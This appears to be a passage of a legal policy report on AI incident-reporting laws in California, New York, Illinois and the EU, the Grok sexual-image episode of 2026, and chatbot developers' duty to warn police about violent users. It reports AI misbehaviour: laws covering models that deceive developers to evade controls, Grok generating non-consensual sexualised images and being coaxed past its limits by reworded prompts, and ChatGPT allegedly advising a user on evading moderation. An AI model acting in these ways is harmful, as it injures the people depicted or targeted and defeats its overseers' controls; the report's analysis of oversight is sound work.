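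Who receives the reports affects enforcement. In New York, the attorney general sues over violations, but the reports go to the financial regulator, which only has to consider passing them on. Illinois avoids this problem by sending every report to both offices.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership statements and pay for running the scheme. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first in the United States.

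All three laws let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the state decides that the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits, and New York would still receive copies of the incident reports.

### How New York's definition changed

The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have told the state about dangers much earlier. The New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required developers to report a "safety incident". The term covered any known case of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed largely on its own. It also covered four kinds of event in which nobody need have been hurt, as long as the event provided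 "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acted on its own in a way that no user had requested;
- someone stole, misused or accidentally released a model's weights, or the weights "escaped";
- a technical or administrative control failed critically;
- someone used a model without authorisation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the whole definition with California's.

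| Event | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amended law of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| A model acts without a user's request, and nobody is hurt | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
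| A critical safeguard fails, and nobody is hurt | Reportable on the same condition | Not reportable, unless the model caused the failure by such deception |
| Loss of control of a model kills one person | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable |

The amended law is stricter in the last case, because one death is enough even if it reveals nothing about larger dangers. In the other three, New York gave up the chance of an early warning. Legislators could have defined the warning signs more precisely instead of removing nearly all of them. The original wording was hard to apply, because AI agents often take steps that no user specifically requested, and developers would have had to decide which of these demonstrated an increased risk of mass casualties. With penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, cautious lawyers might have reported almost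 everything.

Developers won other concessions in the amendment, which cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also removed both a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and a duty to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Hochul had first proposed extending the reporting deadline to 15 days, but legislators kept it at 72 hours, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

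New York's new office may partly make up for this. It can write its own rules and consider additional reporting requirements, such as having developers report what they learned after an incident. Its legal case would be weaker if it tried to require reports of events that the legislature deliberately removed from the definition.

### The European duty to report

In the EU, the duty to report depends on what happened to people, infrastructure or property. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

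- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Two parts of the Act use this definition. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The European Commission (2025) treated the two reporting duties as separate in its draft guidelines on serious incidents. A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Until then, Article 55 is the relevant provision for most chatbots.

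The Act presumes that a model belongs in this most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The model's provider must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure, and track and report serious incidents. The provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days.

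The deadlines come from a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), they depend on how severe the incident is:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
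| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time to report starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. Follow-up reports are due until the incident is resolved, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. European reports should also be far more informative than American ones, because the Code calls for the chain of events, the company's response and eventually a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the harm.

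According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act, which makes its dealings with them easier. A developer that does not sign must still report serious incidents under Article 55, but has to show in some other way that its procedures are adequate.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate a developer, order it to correct anything or fine it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that year, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", the European Commission's term for questioning companies about how they assessed and reduced risks.

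The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand information and documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation in California.

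The power to demand documents may be more useful than the fines. A developer can be fined just for giving an incomplete or misleading answer, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so the office does not first have to prove that the model was dangerous. It is unclear whether the office will use these powers aggressively. The Commission has called the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue and perhaps intensify them. Developers may tell regulators more in a cooperative conversation than in a formal investigation, but outsiders learn very little from either.

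### Protection for employees who speak up

An attorney general can punish a developer for hiding an incident only after learning that it happened, and often only an employee can report it. SB 53 therefore bars frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee can report this information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate.

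SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists. The person who gave Reuters Meta's chatbot rules in 2025 would have had no protection under it, both because Reuters is a news agency and because romantic conversations with children do not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. Contractors are also unprotected because legislators removed them from the bill.

The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who sues need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. Officers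 and directors see the disclosures every quarter, except those that accuse them personally.

An engineer outside the safety team can still rely on an older California law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of any law to the authorities. That protection is more useful if the company failed to file a required report than if it did something dangerous but legal.

Illinois protects covered employees much as California does, but also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency. SB 315 also changes the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new Act in good faith. The new provision does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee could argue that it covers talking to a reporter.

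The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors as well as employees.

### A suicide after chatbot conversations

Suppose that two 20-year-olds, one in Sacramento and one in Vienna, die by suicide in February 2027. Both had talked for months to the same chatbot, which discussed methods with them and discouraged them from telling their families. The chatbot runs on a frontier model from a developer that has over $500 million in revenue and signed the European Code. Each family finds the conversations and sends them to the company.

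Under California's law, the death in Sacramento would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident. Nobody stole or altered the model's weights, and the chatbot did not deceive its developer, though it may have helped a user deceive a family. One death is also far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and the definition of that risk does not include encouraging a suicide. Even 60 such deaths would probably not qualify, because the harm must arise from a single incident. A lawyer could argue that a faulty update, like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025, is a single incident because it reaches every user at once, but would still have to show that the model had done something the definition covers.

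The family's best argument is loss of control, because SB 53 does not define the term and a single death is enough. The family could argue that the model acted outside the company's limits if the company's written rules required it to refuse requests about suicide methods. The company would answer that it could have switched the chatbot off at any moment, and that a model that gives bad answers is defective, not out of control. The company's reading seems better, because the family's reading would make every injury that followed a forbidden answer reportable, and legislators who were narrowing the bill are unlikely to have intended that.

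The other duties in SB 53 do not help much either:

- **24-hour warning.** It applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not have applied even if staff had seen the danger in advance.
- **Safety framework.** It must cover catastrophic risk and need not mention suicide.
- **Transparency report.** The company must publish the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, but no information about users who were harmed.
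- **Misleading statements.** A false claim that the chatbot was safe for people in distress is outside the ban, though the attorney general could challenge it under consumer protection law.
- **Whistleblower protection.** An employee who had warned about such conversations would need the older California law, and a reasonable belief that the company had broken some other rule, such as SB 243.

The answer would be the same in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. New York's original bill would probably not have covered the death either, since one suicide is poor evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties. SB 243 would apply if the product qualifies as a companion chatbot, but the yearly reports it requires will give the number of crisis referrals, not deaths. The family can sue, as the Raines did, but no one would have to officially report the death to a state agency.

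The death in Vienna, by contrast, could fall under the AI Act, which covers deaths that an AI system led to, even indirectly. Under the Code, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model may have played a role. If the user had survived with serious harm to their mental health, the developer would have had 15 days.

The developer still decides first whether it reasonably suspects a connection. A company that denied causing the death in Vienna, as OpenAI did in Adam Raine's case, might decide that it had nothing to report, especially if it expected the family's lawyers to obtain the report later. That would be risky, because suspicion is a much lower standard than the proof a court would require, and conversations like these would make suspicion hard to deny. The AI Office could now demand the company's records of the case and fine it for failing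 to report, but only after someone else told the office about the death.

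## Grok's sexual images bring several regulators at once, January 2026

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI deleted the posts and apologised. It said that for about sixteen hours outdated instructions, not the model itself, had led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Officials did little. A Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission. Six days after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

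Less than six months later, Grok began producing sexual images of real people in large numbers. This time regulators in Asia, Europe and North America responded within weeks.

### What users asked for

xAI added Grok to X in December 2024. Users can mention it in a thread, and it replies there in public. In late December 2025 Musk announced that users could have Grok edit any image on X with one click. On 31 December he shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

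Users asked Grok to edit ordinary photographs of women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Some requests seemed designed mainly to humiliate. Grok accepted a request to put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

Software for making fake nudes already existed, but it took more effort to use than Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how a user had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, one public reply to a woman's photograph replaced these steps.

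### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) contains the most widely quoted estimate, that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images on X in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute. The group took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in that period, and an AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic and sexualised. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18, which extrapolates to about 23,000.

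For the larger figure, the 95% margin of error from sampling alone is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its margin is about 4,500, nearly a fifth of the estimate.

Classification errors could matter more. The tool had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of its positive labels that were right with the share of sexualised images it found. If 5% of its positive labels were wrong, the total would include 150,000 images that were not sexualised. The researchers checked the images of children by hand, which removed false positives but could not find images of children that the tool had missed.

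The definition of a sexualised image limits the estimate more than either kind of error. It included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and the researchers saw neither the users' requests nor the original photographs. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who had agreed to the edit, were already wearing a bikini, or do not exist. The estimate is good evidence that Grok was making millions of sexualised images and that its safeguards were failing to protect children, but it does not measure how many people were victims or how many images were illegal.

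*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the evidence when it says that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. A picture of a child in swimwear does not always meet the legal definition, and 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum.

Other researchers used different definitions. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) appeared on 5 January, while the images were still spreading.

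| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images, published 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic sexualised people, including anyone in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
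| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, 19 February to 27 March | Sexualised images of real people without their consent | About 3% |

Conger and colleagues applied their deliberately cautious figure of 41% to the 4.4 million images and got 1.8 million. The two January totals differ by more than a million, but both are too large to have come from a few users who had found a rare flaw.

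### X restricts Grok in stages

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). X put the responsibility on users, with a spokesperson saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content (TechSpot, *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*).

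On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. After that, Grok mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

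X was also slow to remove images Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

Fontana and colleagues collected their data after these restrictions and found non-consensual sexual images throughout the five weeks. Users often worked in small steps, asking for a more revealing outfit, a different pose or more transparent material. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls, and nearly a quarter were private individuals. The study's 3% figure excludes sexualised images that did not involve a request to sexualise a real person, so it cannot be compared directly with January's 65% to measure how far the restrictions reduced the abuse.

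In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

### What the authorities did

| Date, 2026 | Who acted | Legal ground | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Powers to block online services | Both restored access within weeks |
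| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Investigation open, no fine |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices | A letter telling xAI to stop, but apparently no lawsuit |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation open, no fine |
| 23 November | Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | Lawsuits just filed |

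Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

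Ofcom announced that its staff would test X and Grok in February and March using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X, a fault unrelated to the Grok reports. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside its questions about protecting children from pornography without making findings.

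The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Vergnolle read X's three yearly risk reports and found no assessment of Grok in any of them. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it that X had to include it.

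Her argument seems right for the version of Grok that answers in X's threads. It would also simplify the Commission's case, because X could have broken the law by failing to assess the risk, whether or not a particular image was illegal. But on 3 December the investigation was still pending, and the US government was pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less strictly.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days after opening his inquiry. Such a letter carries no penalty, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know about the problem.

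Ten months later, Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits against several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX and xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence). Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Adam Raine's parents make a similar complaint about OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. Virginia also says that limiting the feature to paying users "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

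These are consumer protection cases, so the states mainly have to show that the companies misled the public. Virginia points to X's January statements about the new restrictions, made while users could still create the same images through the app and website. It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the profits from the alleged violations and a court order against further violations. The company replied that "bad actors" had misused Grok, that it had tightened its protections promptly, and that the people who make such images should be prosecuted.

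People shown in the images have also sued xAI. Police have arrested some users for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases because X reported them, and xAI has sued a user (Masnick and Bode). As of early December, no court seems to have decided whether xAI is liable to the people depicted.

Causation should be easier to prove in these lawsuits than in the chatbot suicide cases. A fake nude can injure someone as soon as other people see it, so a plaintiff does not need to explain why someone else acted. Section 230 should also be a weaker defence than it is for ordinary posts, because Grok made the images.

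### Why regulators could move so quickly

The images were public, so regulators, journalists and campaign groups could view and count Grok's replies without waiting for a leak or legal discovery. Adam Raine's conversations, by contrast, were private until his parents searched his devices after his death.

The authorities also already had laws they could use. In Britain, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already a crime, and the Online Safety Act makes such images a priority for platforms to prevent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But the act covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it probably doesn't cover many of the bikini pictures that made up much of Grok's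 output in January.

A legal ban may achieve little if platforms and police do not enforce it. Fontana and colleagues cite research which found that a new US regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people made sexual deepfakes. They also cite a 2024 test in which researchers reported images to X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual sexual content, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement.

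Finally, the same group of companies made the model and ran the platform. Ofcom and the Commission already supervised X, and X could change what Grok posted without asking an outside supplier. If an anonymous app had made the images and X had only hosted them, regulators would have had to find the app's owner, perhaps in another country, while X removed copies one at a time.

These advantages helped regulators open cases, but eleven months later neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a finding on the images. X made its main changes within about two weeks, under pressure from publicity, national blocks and the threat of penalties. The effects of these pressures are hard to separate, but X first limited the feature before either regulator had opened a formal investigation.

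### Private images and models supplied to others

Rules for platforms address only part of the problem. In February, MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported that Ofcom's investigation did not cover xAI, because the Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom can do about illegal images made by standalone chatbots. In this case, Ofcom can investigate whether X let an image spread, but not why xAI's separate app could make it. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, which looks for child sexual abuse material online, has said that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

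The same gap applies to models that developers supply to other businesses. A company could license an image model to the maker of a "nudify" app without running a platform itself.

Other laws fill some of this gap. Virginia's lawsuit covers the app and website because it is about what the companies told consumers. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation in February 2026. Privacy law can apply to anyone who processes a person's photograph, even if they don't publish the result.

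The European Union has gone furthest, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. The ban is part of its AI Act and has applied since 2 December 2026. A company may not sell a system made for this purpose, or one without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban also applies to anyone who uses a system to make such images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

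Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. Her objection is fair for the images that Grok posted on X, since the DSA already required X to deal with them. But the DSA's duties apply only where a platform is involved, while the ban also covers images that never leave a private chat.

The ban's effect will depend on what counts as "reasonable" measures. Grok's restrictions after 14 January blocked most bikini requests but allowed leotards, and users got around them by rewording their requests. A regulator will have to decide how many such failures are too many for a company's measures to be reasonable. The ban may also be hard to apply to a developer that supplies only the underlying model, because it is written for finished AI systems and the business that builds the app is the more obvious target.

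Private images are also much harder to discover. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents could reveal some, but only if the developer looks for them and reports its own failure. Otherwise regulators will depend on outside testers, arrests and complaints from victims, and many victims may never learn that an image of them exists.

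## Violent plans told to chatbots and the question of warning the police, 2026

A chatbot developer's software can scan private chats that the police cannot see, and its staff may read them. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. She also injured 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

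### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and decided this account did not qualify. The company said it avoided reporting people too readily because a police visit can be distressing, according to *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*.

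She evaded the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has systems to stop banned users from returning, but it found the new account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

The public learned of the ban from the *Journal* later that February, and OpenAI then confirmed it. OpenAI had already contacted the RCMP, but only after the shooting. British Columbia's government says OpenAI representatives attended a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack and did not mention the account. A day later, they asked the province for a contact at the RCMP.

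Canadian politicians wanted to know why a company in San Francisco had made this decision alone. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. Federal ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February and called the meeting "disappointing". Two days later OpenAI announced changes to its procedures and said it would refer the same account to the police if the company discovered it now, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. In April, Altman apologised in a letter to a local newspaper. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

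OpenAI's concession is important because the company had changed its own rule while the facts of the case stayed the same. No law had set the earlier rule. The European AI Act and California's SB 53 would not have filled the gap, since their reporting duties depend mainly on harm that has already happened, not on a user's plans.

People still disagree about who made the decision. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and that thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints also allege that Chris Lehane, who runs the company's public relations and policy work, or someone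 under him overruled the investigators with Altman's approval.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and said the investigators report to Kwon. The plaintiffs make the allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not know it first-hand, so they need evidence from discovery to support it. Their case does not depend on Lehane's involvement. If trained investigators did recommend calling the police, a jury could find the refusal careless regardless of who was responsible for it.

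### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University (FSU) and injured six other people. Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, is accused of the shooting. In its June 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious. ChatGPT allegedly replied that an attack with fewer victims could still get national coverage if it happened at a major college or the attacker was a student. The state says he also asked when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate his Glock handgun minutes before he started shooting.

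Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026. He also opened a criminal investigation that month, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Prosecutors had already reviewed Ikner's conversations. A criminal charge of helping a killer would normally require proof that the company knew what he intended, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. In June the state said the investigation was continuing.

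That proof may be difficult to find, because Florida's account does not include any warning that reached OpenAI's staff before the shooting. The complaint is about ChatGPT's answers. Several of the alleged answers would be harmless in almost any other conversation, since many students want to know when a building is busy. They look dangerous only alongside the questions about killing. Software that assessed each message separately could miss the danger, a problem also raised in complaints about how OpenAI handled Adam Raine's messages.

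OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one victim's lawsuit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company also invoked the First Amendment. The widow of one of the men killed replied that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

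### When the law requires a warning

Under American law, people ordinarily have no duty to stop someone else from committing a crime or to warn the victim. For example, someone who overhears a stranger planning a murder is not legally required to act. The two main exceptions are people who helped create the danger and people who have a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim, as a jailer has with a prisoner. Both must take reasonable care.

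The California Supreme Court extended the second exception to therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, had told a university psychologist in 1969 that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

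The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. Psychiatrists objected that they could not predict violence reliably and would give many needless warnings. The court answered that saving lives justified some needless warnings.

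Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and did so after the county released him. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable person. California's legislature then limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

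OpenAI relies on this narrower version. In a motion that became public on 7 December 2026, it argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed the motion weeks earlier.

### How far a developer resembles a therapist

The comparison between OpenAI and a therapist is poor for an ordinary ChatGPT user. A therapist examines one patient at a time, is trained to judge what patients mean, and can sometimes have a dangerous patient committed to hospital, while OpenAI's employees never look at most conversations. The comparison becomes much better once investigators have read someone's conversations and discussed whether she is dangerous. OpenAI also had some control over Van Rootselaar because it could ban her, but this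 control was weak because she could open another account.

If a duty to warn the police began only when staff read a conversation, developers could avoid it by reading less. A legislature could deal with this by requiring large developers to look for threats, but a court deciding one family's case would find it hard to design such a system.

The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI had taken on the job of reviewing threats and therefore had to do it carefully. Courts usually accept this argument only if the attempt made the danger worse or somebody relied on it. Nobody at the school knew about the review, so nobody there could have relied on it.

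It is still not fully known how specific Van Rootselaar's threats were. OpenAI refused to give the conversations to British Columbia's government and later asked the court to keep them sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected that request but allowed narrow redactions, mainly of instructions for making weapons and the names of living people. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on 8 December, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. The parties still have to settle what happens to the complete transcripts.

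OpenAI says the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers help OpenAI against the charge that ChatGPT was a willing accomplice, but they help less on whether it should have warned the police, because an account with that many refusals is unusual and easy to pick out. Refusals are automatic, though, so they don't prove any employee knew about them. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT also advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun.

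The plaintiffs also allege that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer version, said she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. If so, ChatGPT probably mattered less in the months before the attack. But this doesn't affect whether OpenAI should have called the police the previous June.

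The requirement of an identifiable victim may be the hardest for the plaintiffs to meet. "Real people" could mean named classmates, everyone at one school, or nobody in particular. A stalking lawsuit in California fits the therapist rule more closely, because the user's conversations may have named the plaintiff, whom OpenAI could then have warned. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says that OpenAI had deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity but failed to warn anyone named in his conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

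Requiring an identifiable victim makes sense for warnings to victims, since a therapist cannot warn a whole city. There is less reason to require one before calling the police, who can visit the person who made the threat, check for guns and speak to the family without knowing who the target is. Courts could reasonably treat a threat against a particular school as specific enough to require a call to the police, but that would extend *Tarasoff*.

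A duty to warn would not by itself establish causation. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* did call the police, but his patient, Poddar, still killed Tatiana Tarasoff. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, so the plaintiffs would have to show that a warning then would probably have led the RCMP to take steps that still protected people the following February.

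The first exception, for those who create a danger, may suit some plaintiffs better. If ChatGPT helped an attacker plan, plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI contributed to the danger and so owed a duty of care even without a special relationship. Judge Conway relied on a similar rule in *Garcia*, applying Florida law, so her reasoning could help the FSU victims. They would still have to prove that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to a man who could have found much of the same information elsewhere.

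### The arithmetic of false alarms

Any duty to report would apply to a very large number of harmless people. Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot in a year and that one in a million, or 1,000 people, tells it about a real plan for serious violence. The developer's software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. All these figures are invented, and the true number of planners is probably unknown even to developers. The chance that a flagged user has a real plan is then:

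(0.9 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0009

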